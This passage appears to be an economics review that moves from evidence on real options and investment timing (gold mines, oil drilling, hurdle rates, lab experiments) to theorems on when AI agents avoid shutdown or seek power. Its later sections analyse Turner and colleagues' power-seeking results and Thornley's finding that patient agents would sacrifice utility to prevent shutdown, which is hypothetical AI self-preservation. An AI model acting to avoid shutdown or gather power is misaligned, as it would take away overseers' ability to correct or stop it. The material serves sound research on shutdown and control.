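The pattern may partly reflect which firms the records cover. Waits were longest in the 1950s and 1960s, when real rates were low. The share-price database that Jovanovic and Rousseau used covers only the New York Stock Exchange until 1961, then adds the American Stock Exchange and, after 1971, Nasdaq. If firms on the added exchanges tended to be younger, including them would have lowered the average wait even if no firm had changed its plans.

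Jovanovic and Rousseau's other tests gave mixed results. The value of newly listed firms, as a share of the whole stock market, rises with the real interest rate up to about 2.5% and then falls, as the model predicts. They count the rising part as statistically significant, but the estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error, and with 12 observations the usual threshold is about 2.3. The model also implies that firms in capital-intensive industries should wait longer to list, but they found no sign of this across 49 sectors.

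Jovanovic and Rousseau found no clear relation between interest rates and total private investment, most of which comes from established firms. Chetty cites several earlier studies with the same result, and suggests that opposite effects on the timing and the amount of investment could cancel out. But he also cites later studies that compared firms and industries that tax reforms affected differently. These studies found that the cost of capital matters more in the long run, at least in some sectors.

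Interest rates can also differ between firms at the same date. Chetty describes research by Hellmann and Puri on Silicon Valley start-ups in the 1990s. These start-ups took an average of 2.6 years to bring a product to market, but those funded by venture capitalists, who charge a high effective rate of interest, were much quicker than the others. Hellmann and Puri used the firms' earlier characteristics to argue that venture capitalists had not simply picked the faster ones. But venture capitalists also give advice and press managers for results, so the high interest rate is not the only possible reason these firms were quicker.

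### Opening and closing gold mines

A mine owner can close a mine when the price of its metal is low and reopen it when the price recovers, but both steps cost money. The owner should therefore keep an open mine going through moderate losses, and leave a closed mine shut until the price is well above the mine's running costs. When the price is between the closing and reopening prices, what the owner does this year depends on whether the mine was open last year. Economists call this dependence hysteresis.

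In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) studied the opening and closing of 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. From 1988 to 1993, the price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce to $330, and the share of usable mines that owners had closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. After allowing for prices and costs, Moel and Tufano estimated that a mine open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, compared with 16% for a closed mine.

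A mine that its owner had abandoned without saying so would stay shut when prices recovered, and would look like evidence of hysteresis. Moel and Tufano repeated the analysis without 46 mines that still had reserves but had produced nothing for at least two consecutive years, and their main results did not change.

Moel and Tufano also found that owners were more likely to keep mines open when interest rates were high. Theory predicts this, because closing a mine costs money immediately and prevents losses only later. However, when Moel and Tufano used nominal interest rates, the price of gold no longer seemed to affect the owners' decisions, which is hard to believe. Gold prices and interest rates had tended to rise and fall together over the decade (their correlation was 0.60), so the analysis could not separate their effects. With everything adjusted for inflation, both had the predicted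 effect. But all the mines faced the same market interest rate, so the result depends on how that one rate changed over ten years.

The gold-mine study also does not isolate the effect of patience. In the model that Moel and Tufano tested, the payout rate is the fee that owners of gold can earn by lending it. If the interest rate rises and this fee does not, the model values a mine as if the price of gold will grow faster. This gives the owner a second reason to keep the mine open, in addition to the heavier discounting of future savings. The test is therefore closer to Pindyck's comparison with a fixed payout rate than to a change in one owner's patience.

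### How firms respond to uncertain prices

The gold mines also provide a test of whether owners take uncertainty into account. In real options theory, a more volatile gold price makes an owner slower both to close a mine and to reopen it. A manager who recalculated the mine's present value every year and closed it whenever that value was negative would ignore volatility. Moel and Tufano found that a typical increase in volatility raised the chance that an open mine would stay open from 91.5% to 94%. The effect on closed mines was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the sample contained only ten reopenings for economic reasons.

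Moel and Tufano then used the data up to 1996 to forecast which mines would be open in 1997. Their model was right for 91% of mines, compared with 72% for a forecast that every mine would stay as it was in 1996, though the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out volatility made the model's forecasts much worse.

Oil drilling allows a more demanding test because researchers can check the size of the response as well as its direction. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, combined data on drilling in Texas with a model of when firms should drill. He measured expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect how much traders expect the oil price to move. Drilling responded to changes in volatility about as much as the theory predicts. Volatility measured from option prices also predicted firms' decisions better than past volatility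 did, which suggests that firms were looking ahead. Kellogg calculated that ignoring changes in volatility would cost a firm a significant amount of money, which may help explain why firms paid attention to them.

Later evidence from the era of horizontal drilling shows an effect in the same direction. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of US oil rigs since 2012 and found that more uncertainty about oil prices significantly reduces drilling. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the expansion of Canadian copper mines with the copper price at which the theory predicts expansion. The theory explained both the timing and size of the investments well.

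These three studies support the theory's explanation of why firms wait at all, but none of them tests the effect of the discount rate. A firm could respond correctly to volatility while using the same discount rate every year, so evidence of this kind cannot show that a more patient firm waits longer.

Firms also respond to things that the standard models leave out. In *Real Option Exercise*, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020) found that peers' drilling decisions explain a firm's own drilling decisions as well as volatility does. Firms may still be waiting rationally, since a neighbour's well can reveal whether the rock nearby is worth drilling, or they may be imitating their peers.

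Decisions about the gold mines departed more clearly from theory. An owner should judge each mine on its own prospects, but Moel and Tufano found that firms were more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs. In one of their estimates, an open mine had a 65% chance of staying open if its owner had other mines and a 37% chance if its owner had none. To test whether savings from shared facilities explained this, they checked whether other mines in the same state or province mattered more than distant ones, and found no difference. They suspect the cause is how companies divide money among their operations.

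### Why companies demand high returns

Companies often refuse projects that the ordinary present-value rule would accept. Chetty cites surveys of the chief executives of large US companies by Lawrence Summers (1987) and by James Poterba and Summers (1995). In these surveys, hurdle rates were typically two to three times the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require.

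Even a patient firm would demand a high return on a project that it could postpone. In McDonald and Siegel's model, with a cost of capital of 4% and no growth, a firm should require a return of two to three times the cost of capital when volatility is between 20% and 33%. The stock market's volatility is about 20%, so ordinary uncertainty can explain the surveyed hurdle rates even if managers are patient.

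Few companies calculate the value of waiting explicitly, although Chetty mentions a 1999 article that described such calculations at Airbus, Hewlett-Packard, Chevron and Enron. A high hurdle rate may have much the same effect at other companies. According to Chetty, McDonald argued in 2000 that companies' hurdle rates work well as rules of thumb for the option to wait.

A high hurdle rate is a crude way to account for the option to wait, because it penalizes late income, whereas the option is a reason to demand more value from any project. Suppose two projects each cost 100, and one pays 120 after a year while the other pays 200 after ten years. A firm whose true discount rate is 12% values the payments at 107 and 64, so it accepts the quick project and rejects the slow one. A firm whose true rate is 4% values them at 115 and 135. Because both projects are uncertain and can be postponed,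 this second firm might require a value of at least 1.3 times the cost. It would then accept the slow project and wait on the quick one. If it used a 12% hurdle rate as its rule of thumb instead, it would make the same choices as the first firm.

A hurdle rate meant to allow for the option to wait should also vary between projects. It should be higher for a specialized factory than for a fleet of trucks that the firm could resell, and there is no reason to raise it for an opportunity that will disappear tomorrow. An impatient firm would instead discount the income from all of these at the same high rate. Evidence that firms lower their hurdle rates for reversible or now-or-never projects would therefore favour the option explanation. High rates alone do not show that firms are allowing for the option to wait, since firms might also use them to correct for optimistic forecasts or to ration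 managers' time.

If the hurdle rate includes an allowance for waiting, it need not follow market interest rates closely. The following table shows the yearly return a project should offer before the firm builds it, according to the standard model with no growth and 20% volatility.

| Discount rate | Everlasting project | 50-year project | 20-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
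| 4% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| 8% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| 12% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 19.4% |

When the discount rate falls from 4% to 2%, the correct hurdle rate drops by almost three percentage points for a project that lasts forever, but only about one point for a 50-year project. For a 20-year project it rises by one and a half points, because the firm is now more willing to wait for something better. A company that builds both 20-year and 50-year projects may therefore be making only a small mistake if it keeps a single hurdle rate for all of them as interest rates fall. An outsider who mistook that unchanged hurdle rate for the company's discount rate would wrongly conclude that the company had not become more patient.

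### Timing games in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows the correct threshold and can see how far each player is from it. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave players an investment whose value fluctuated at random around a rising trend. The players could pay a fixed cost at any time to collect the current value. But the opportunity could vanish at any moment, leaving anyone still waiting with nothing.

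The risk of losing the opportunity works as a discount rate, like the risk of collapse in McDonald and Siegel's model. For a player who cares only about average winnings, a 5% chance each second that the opportunity vanishes is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95 per second. The players' own patience hardly matters over such short periods, so the game tests whether people respond correctly to a given discount rate but cannot show whether naturally patient people wait longer.

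Since the payoff is a single sum and its path does not depend on the risk of expiry, players should wait for a higher value when that risk is lower. The researchers used four combinations of trend, volatility and expiry risk. The optimal threshold was low in one, medium in two and high in one.

Players with the low optimal threshold invested at close to the right value on average. The others invested too early, although those with higher optimal thresholds waited for higher values. The working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that each of the 69 players had 80 opportunities to invest, and that their thresholds were approaching the optimum by the last 20. Players differed most from one another when the optimal threshold was high.

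The working paper also reports that the players responded too weakly to differences in volatility and the risk of expiry. If managers behave the same way, a change in interest rates will shift the timing of investment less than the formulas imply, even when managers understand that waiting has value.

Players may have taken so long to learn partly because their mistakes cost them little. When the best plan is to wait until a project is worth twice its cost, investing at one and a half times the cost loses only about 11% of the plan's average value. Luck can easily hide a difference that small in a single round. According to Oprea and colleagues, players reacted reliably after losing money by investing too early. Their reactions to opportunities that vanished while they waited were stronger on average but varied much more from person to person. In simulations, this way of learning eventually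 led to a nearly optimal threshold, but a company that builds one steel plant every 20 years gets far fewer than 80 chances to practise.

People may also recognize that an option is valuable without knowing when to use it. In an experiment published in 2005, Yavas and Sirmans found that participants invested earlier than is optimal under real options theory. But when the same participants bid for the right to invest, their bids included a premium for the option to wait.

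In *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) made the rate at which the opportunity expires uncertain. Suppose a prize starts at zero, grows by the same amount every year and has a 10% yearly risk of disappearing. The best time to collect it is after 10 years. If the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the best time is after about 14 and a half years, because a prize that has survived that long probably has the lower risk. An uncertain discount rate works like a lower one for distant payoffs for the same reason. The players did wait longer when the expiry rate was more uncertain.

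The players also waited longer when they did not know the probabilities, a situation economists call ambiguity. The model predicts the opposite for people who dislike ambiguity, so the players behaved as if they liked it.

In other experiments, waiting brings information instead of a changing price. In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), participants could choose between uncertain options immediately or buy more information first. They bought too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap, and lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. Like the players in the investment game, they adjusted too little when the cost of waiting changed.

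## Theorems about artificial agents that keep options open

The investors in the earlier models share one known goal, money. Safety researchers usually cannot assume they know a future AI agent's goal, so they ask which actions would serve a wide range of goals. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued informally that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into theorems about Markov decision processes.

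The theorems hold fixed the states, the actions and the chances of moving from one state to another, and let the rewards vary. Each state has one reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The agent always follows the best policy for its rewards. After shutdown, it collects the shutdown state's reward forever. Shutdown is therefore the best outcome for some reward functions, and the theorems are about how many reward functions this is true for.

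### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how much an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER of state s = (1−γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that, leaving only the rewards from the next step onward. The factor (1−γ)/γ equals the discount rate ρ. A reward of 1 at every later step is worth 1/ρ, so multiplying by ρ converts the total into a figure per step.

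In the paper's main example, each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. If an agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it picks the larger of two rewards. The larger reward averages 2/3, so the current state has a POWER of 2/3, and neither figure depends on γ.

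Without the rescaling, the average value of the state with two lasting choices exceeds that of shutdown by γ/(6(1−γ)), which is 0.17 at a γ of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 16.5 at 0.99. The gap in POWER is 1/6 at every γ. So in this example, a more patient agent gains more from the extra choice in total but not per step. The total grows only because a patient agent puts more weight on all future rewards, just as a lower discount rate raises the value of any perpetual income.

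For other states, POWER does change with γ. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay for good or visit a neighbour, but must come straight back after each visit. At the next step the agent can get the better of two rewards, which is worth 2/3 on average. One step later it is in the original state whichever it chose, where the average reward is 1/2. These two averages alternate forever. An impatient agent cares mainly about the next step, so the state's POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is low and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

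POWER can also rise with γ. Suppose a state leads only to a corridor, which takes one step to pass through and leads to three final states. The agent has no choice about its next step, but it can choose one of the three final states for all later steps, so the first state's POWER is ½ + γ/4.

| State | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
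| Two lasting choices | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One lasting choice and a neighbour to visit | 0.652 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Corridor to three final states | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.748 |

The corridor state has less POWER than the state with two lasting choices when the discount factor γ is below 2/3, and more when γ is above 2/3. Greater patience therefore raises the relative value of options that arrive late and remain available, but not of all options.

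Turner and colleagues also connect POWER with irreversibility. They prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. This limit is 0.5 when γ is 0.5, and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A very patient agent can therefore lose much POWER in a single step only by making a move that it cannot undo in one step.

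### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If shutdown were the only state that ever carried a reward, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each set of rewards with versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The player either dies at once to a ghost or survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which allows six assignments. Dying is the best outcome in two of them, and surviving to get one of the fruits is best in the other four.

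In this sense, a statement holds for most reward functions if, whatever numbers one starts with, at least as many rearrangements support it as contradict it. This allows a tie. Turner and colleagues add conditions that rule out a tie in every case, usually that one action offers something extra that is the best choice for some rewards. They apply the same count to probability distributions over rewards. When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform example, rearranging the states doesn't change the distribution, so the count becomes an ordinary comparison of averages or probabilities.

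The count gives every rearrangement the same weight, but engineers do not choose rewards at random from these rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Philosophers have raised further objections. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

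### Results that hold at every discount factor

Some of the theorems hold for any γ from 0 to 1. They require one state's possible futures to contain a copy of another's.

Two states, left and right, each have a neighbour the agent can visit. From the left state, the agent can stay put or go back and forth between that state and its neighbour. From the right state, it can do either of these or move to the neighbour and stay there. Swapping the left pair of states with the right pair matches every future available from the left state to one available from the right state, which also has one additional future.

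Suppose some set of rewards makes the left state worth 8 and the right state worth 5. Exchanging the rewards of the two pairs makes the right state worth at least 8, because the agent can now follow the plan there that was best on the left. It makes the left state worth at most 5, because anything the agent can do there matches something it could do on the right under the old rewards. Every set of rewards that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and no two sets share a partner. So of all the rearrangements that favour one side, at least half favour the right.

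The discount factor doesn't affect this argument because matching futures deliver their rewards at the same dates, so the agent gives each step the same weight in both futures.

Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. If the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another, the first action leads to at least as much POWER and is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions and at every γ. The result requires some conditions on how the agent can move between the parts of the environment that the two actions lead to, such as that no third action lets it reach either part. In one example, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options and add none, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

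When the discount factor γ is 0, the advantage of keeping options open can disappear. The agent compares only the rewards of the next states and ignores where those states lead. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each next state is equally likely to have the higher reward.

Exact copies are rare. The corridor state leads to more final states than the state with two lasting choices, but the agent reaches them one step later, so swapping states cannot make the arrival times match. This is why the order of the two states in the table depends on γ. Irregular chance events can also prevent a match. Shutdown passes the test in simple cases, such as when the only other action leads directly to a state where the agent can remain. In most environments, the alternatives to shutdown take more steps to reach, and a different kind of theorem applies.

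### Results for perfectly patient agents

When γ equals 1, the sum of rewards usually does not converge, so Turner and colleagues consider an average-optimal agent, which maximises its long-run reward per step. This agent ignores temporary rewards and losses because they do not affect an average taken over an endless future. For example, it is indifferent to passing through a thousand low-reward states first.

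Only long-run outcomes matter to this agent. It might stay in one state, cycle through several, or, if chance is involved, spend certain fractions of its time in different states. The theorem compares sets of these outcomes instead of whole futures. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then for most reward functions average-optimal agents end up in the first set at least as often as in the second. The paths to the two sets need not match.

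It follows that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown if they could instead remain in at least two other states. Shutdown is a single long-run outcome, so these agents tend to end up elsewhere. Since an agent can never leave shutdown, it must never enter it if it is to end up elsewhere. If rewards are independent and uniform and there are 1,000 other final states, shutdown is the best outcome for only one reward function in 1,001. In Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues count thousands of long-run outcomes that remain open to a player who escapes the nearest ghost.

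The same reasoning is less informative about states that the agent can leave. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, because there are many other places to idle. But they may still pass through it or pause there.

The theorem is also about where agents end up, not every action they take on the way. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, at γ = 1 with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For most of them it is a detour, like going to a large railway junction when the destination is within walking distance. POWER and the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal rank the actions the same way at a fork where each action leads to a separate set of outcomes and one set contains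 a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

#### Agents that are almost perfectly patient

Real agents have a γ below 1, but the results for POWER carry over to them if γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at values of γ just below 1.

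The paper does not extend the result about shutdown in this way. It proves that, for any given rewards, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises, so the proportion of reward functions that favour an action settles at a limit as γ approaches 1. But an average-optimal agent may be indifferent between two policies that a very patient agent would still rank by the rewards earned along the way. The paper leaves the connection between the two kinds of agent to future work.

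How close γ must be to 1 depends on the rewards and how many steps it takes to reach them. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.60 at every step, starting with the next one. The only alternative is a final state that gives 0.61 at every step, but the agent reaches it on the fifth step and receives no reward before then. An average-optimal agent avoids shutdown, but an agent that discounts does so only if γ is above about 0.996, because a gain of 0.01 per step takes a long time to make up for four steps without reward.

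### How patience changes the odds

A small example lets us calculate the odds at every γ. An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a single final state, which could represent shutdown. The other leads to a hub, where the agent spends one step before moving to any of n other final states. All the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let A be the reward of the single final state, H the reward of the hub and M the highest reward among the n states beyond it. Going to the hub brings H once and then M forever. Converted to a figure per step, the hub is better when

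(1−γ)H + γM > A

The left side always lies between 0 and 1. Because A is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the chance that A is lower than the left side equals the average of the left side. H averages 1/2 and M averages n/(n+1), so

chance that the hub is better = ½ + γ(n−1)/(2(n+1))

| Final states beyond the hub | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
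| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 65% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 87% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The formula multiplies the effect of patience by the effect of the number of options. If the hub leads to only one final state, patience has no effect on the chance. If γ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of final states cannot raise the chance above 75%, because the agent puts half its weight on the hub's own reward.

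These odds describe a population of reward functions, and for some of them raising γ turns the agent away from the hub. If the reward is 0.9 at the hub, 0.6 at the single final state and 0.5 at the best state beyond the hub, the agent goes to the hub when γ is below 0.75 and to the single final state when γ is above it. With two final states beyond the hub, raising γ from 0 to 1 makes a quarter of reward functions switch to the hub and a twelfth switch away, so the share that favor the hub rises from 50% to 66.7%. With ten final states, fewer than 1% switch away. Raising γ therefore makes an agent with unknown rewards more likely to keep its options open.

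### The same behaviour at different discount factors

Patience affects the odds in the example only because the distribution of rewards stays the same. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any rewards and any two values of γ strictly between 0 and 1, there are new rewards that make exactly the same policies optimal at the second value as the original rewards do at the first. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes this as transferring incentives across discount rates.

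The method starts from the value of each state under the old rewards and old discount factor. If the new discount factor is γ′, the new reward of a state is

old value of the state − γ′ × highest average old value that the agent can reach at the next step

Adding back the discounted value of the next state then restores the old value. Every state keeps its value, so the agent ranks its actions as before.

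An agent can go directly to a final state with a reward of 0.6 per step, or pass through a hub with no reward to a final state with a reward of 1 per step. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, going directly is worth 6 and going through the hub is worth 9, so the agent goes to the hub. At a γ of 0.5, the values are 1.2 and 1, so the agent goes directly. The next table gives the rewards that would make an agent with a γ of 0.5 behave like one with a γ of 0.9.

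| State | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Value | Equivalent reward at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Single final state | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hub | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Final state beyond the hub | 1 | 10 | 5 |

With the rewards in the last column, an agent with a γ of 0.5 also values the hub at 9 and the single final state at 6. The hub now gives an immediate reward of 4. In effect, the agent now gets rewarded in advance for reaching a good position, so it no longer needs to look far ahead.

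Passing up an immediate gain to keep options open therefore doesn't prove that an agent is patient. It may be impatient but have rewards that favour the intermediate steps. Tannira and Bettencourt's warning about inferring people's impatience from their choices applies to artificial agents too. Knowing the rewards removes the ambiguity in this example, because with the rewards in the second column only a patient agent goes to the hub.

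The result also means that any behaviour that is optimal for a patient agent, such as avoiding shutdown, is optimal for an impatient agent with different rewards. The theorems about patience are therefore about the proportion of rewards that make a behaviour optimal, and this proportion depends on which rewards are considered. Converting independent uniform rewards at γ = 0.9 into equivalent rewards at γ = 0.5 does not produce independent uniform rewards. In the table, the hub's new reward depends on what lies beyond it, so the new rewards are not independent.

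### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy, and Turner and colleagues discuss a case where this changes which of two states gives the agent more POWER. One action leads to a state from which two final states are easy to reach. Another leads to a state with three final states, but reaching two of them requires the agent to find, for each, one particular action among an astronomically large number. At γ = 1 with uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that never finds the two hidden actions can reach only one final state from the second, so its effective POWER there is 1/2. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, in which a buyer does not have the power to win just because some choice of ticket would win.

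Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with a weaker one called retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, as input. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcome set A, there are n rearrangements of that setting that lead to outcome set B, and that none of the rearranged settings coincide. Then settings that lead to B outnumber settings that lead to A by at least n to 1.

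The procedure need not be intelligent. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. But a procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its settings never changes the result. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent picks its opening move from five actions by choosing the one with the highest immediate reward. At least four times as many settings lead it to choose an action other than "down" as lead it to choose "down".

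This strengthens the original theorems, which showed only that the larger set does at least as well as the smaller. The criterion contains no discount factor. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge considers only immediate reward, yet still tends to choose from the larger set of actions. Patience matters only when the additional outcomes lie in the future, because the agent must then give them enough weight for a change in their rewards to alter its choice.

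In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) removes discounting in another way, by using finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome.

#### Goals that fit the training

Training also restricts the goals an agent is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that learns a goal consistent with its behaviour in training. In one of their examples, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that learned to reach the coin and one that learned to reach the end of the level would behave identically until someone moved the coin.

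The result assumes that training picks at random among all the goals that fit it, and that the agent then reaches a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of the unfamiliar states does not affect how well a goal fits the training, so the counting argument applies to those states. If the agent can choose shutdown, it avoids doing so for at least n/(n+1) of the goals, where n is the number of unfamiliar states that meet a condition involving the discount factor γ.

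A state counts towards n only if the agent can revisit it forever and the discounted number of visits is greater than one. For a state that the agent enters on step k and never leaves, this number is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). Such a state two steps away therefore counts if γ is above 0.5, one ten steps away if γ is above about 0.82, and one a hundred steps away if γ is above about 0.97. With ten such states two steps away and another ninety ten steps away, the guaranteed share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown is 91% at a γ of 0.7 and 99% at 0.9. This share is larger for more patient agents because more distant states count.

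Krakovna and Kramar's model also differs from Turner and colleagues' in that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. No reward in Krakovna and Kramar's model is negative. Suppose shutdown pays 0.9 and the only alternative is a state that pays 0.1 at every step, which the agent can enter immediately. An agent with a γ above about 0.89 then prefers to keep running, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model, where shutdown would pay 0.9 at every step, the agent prefers shutdown at every γ.

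## What a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, an agent avoids shutdown by taking a different action and loses only the rewards it passes up. An investor, by contrast, always has to pay. The AI models closest to an investment decision are therefore those in which avoiding shutdown has a price, because they show how the highest price an agent would accept depends on its patience.

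### Thornley's patience theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His setting resembles a Markov decision process without a reward function, because his agents have already been trained. Such an agent has beliefs about which trajectory (sequence of states and actions) each action would lead to. It also has preferences among trajectories, but these need not come from a discounted sum of rewards.

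Two of his theorems leave out what an agent gives up to influence the button. Under them, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed tries to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent with detailed preferences is rarely neutral between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six.

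In practice, influencing the shutdown button would use time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals. Thornley's third theorem shows that losing these resources will not always deter a patient agent. He measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step with a number called utility, and makes four assumptions. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. They are also complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Finally, it is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown date, a condition Thornley calls Pareto Indifference.

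A patient agent, in the sense used here, accepts less utility at one step in return for enough extra utility later. Suppose an agent would give up one unit today to gain two units next week, and likes its original trajectory at least as much as one that ends in shutdown next week. By transitivity, it prefers making the sacrifice and continuing to making no sacrifice and shutting down. If it instead prefers shutdown to its original trajectory, a similar argument shows that it would accept a loss today to cause shutdown. A more patient agent would sacrifice more utility in either case, but its patience does not determine whether it would do so to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

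In Thornley's example, an agent can discover 50 facts now and then shut down, or spend this step preventing shutdown and discover 101 facts at the next step. It values a step without discoveries the same as shutdown. If the agent discounts each step by a constant factor γ, it prevents shutdown whenever γ is above about one-half. To get the 101 facts, it would give up as many as 90 facts now if γ is 0.9, and 99 if γ is 0.99. Patience matters far more if the agent would go on discovering 101 facts at every later step. It would then give up about 909 facts now if γ is 0.9, and almost 10,000 if γ is 0.99.

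The theorem describes only how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, so it leaves open how much the agent would actually have to give up. Thornley considers training impatient agents, by giving lower rewards for later achievements, and asks whether people could always make interfering with shutdown require a greater sacrifice than such agents would accept. He finds the idea promising but sees a trade-off, because an agent needs some patience to be useful. An agent with no patience at all would care only about the current step, which lasts just until its next action, so it would seem to flail about.

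### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent's preference for staying on when nobody has asked it to stop reveals little about how it would respond to a request. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. He directs this argument at Thornley's first theorem, which assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the shutdown button. He asks whether the theorem supports the fear that people could not stop an agent about to cause a catastrophe.

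Thorstad argues that a shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose an agent that cares about human welfare values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a disaster. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and shutting down is better. The request also gives an agent that respects people's preferences a new reason to comply, so the agent is no longer indifferent to whether it interferes with the shutdown.

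The argument about beliefs works only if the agent cares about the outcome that worries the person making the request. Thorstad accepts that an agent without this concern might resist, but he thinks those who fear this must argue for it. He does not think the difficulty of building agents that always do what people want shows that agents would ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI and a human who each have private information, where the AI can wait for the human's decision instead of acting. Giving either of them more information can make the AI wait more often or less often, even under idealized assumptions.

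Thorstad does not discuss the patience theorem, which does not need the assumption he attacks. If disobeying a request lowers the agent's utility at that step, Pareto Indifference can still hold, and a patient agent might accept that loss. The objection is stronger if no amount of later utility can make up for disobedience. Such an agent may distinguish between two trajectories with equal utilities and shutdown dates because it disobeyed in only one of them. If it does, Pareto Indifference fails and the theorem does not apply.

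Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that they had trained such an aversion. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its aversion might fail when the stakes are much higher. Thorstad replies that agents need this special training only if they would otherwise tend to ignore requests to stop. He also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and he argues that current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. Theorems about preferences cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which preferences training produces.

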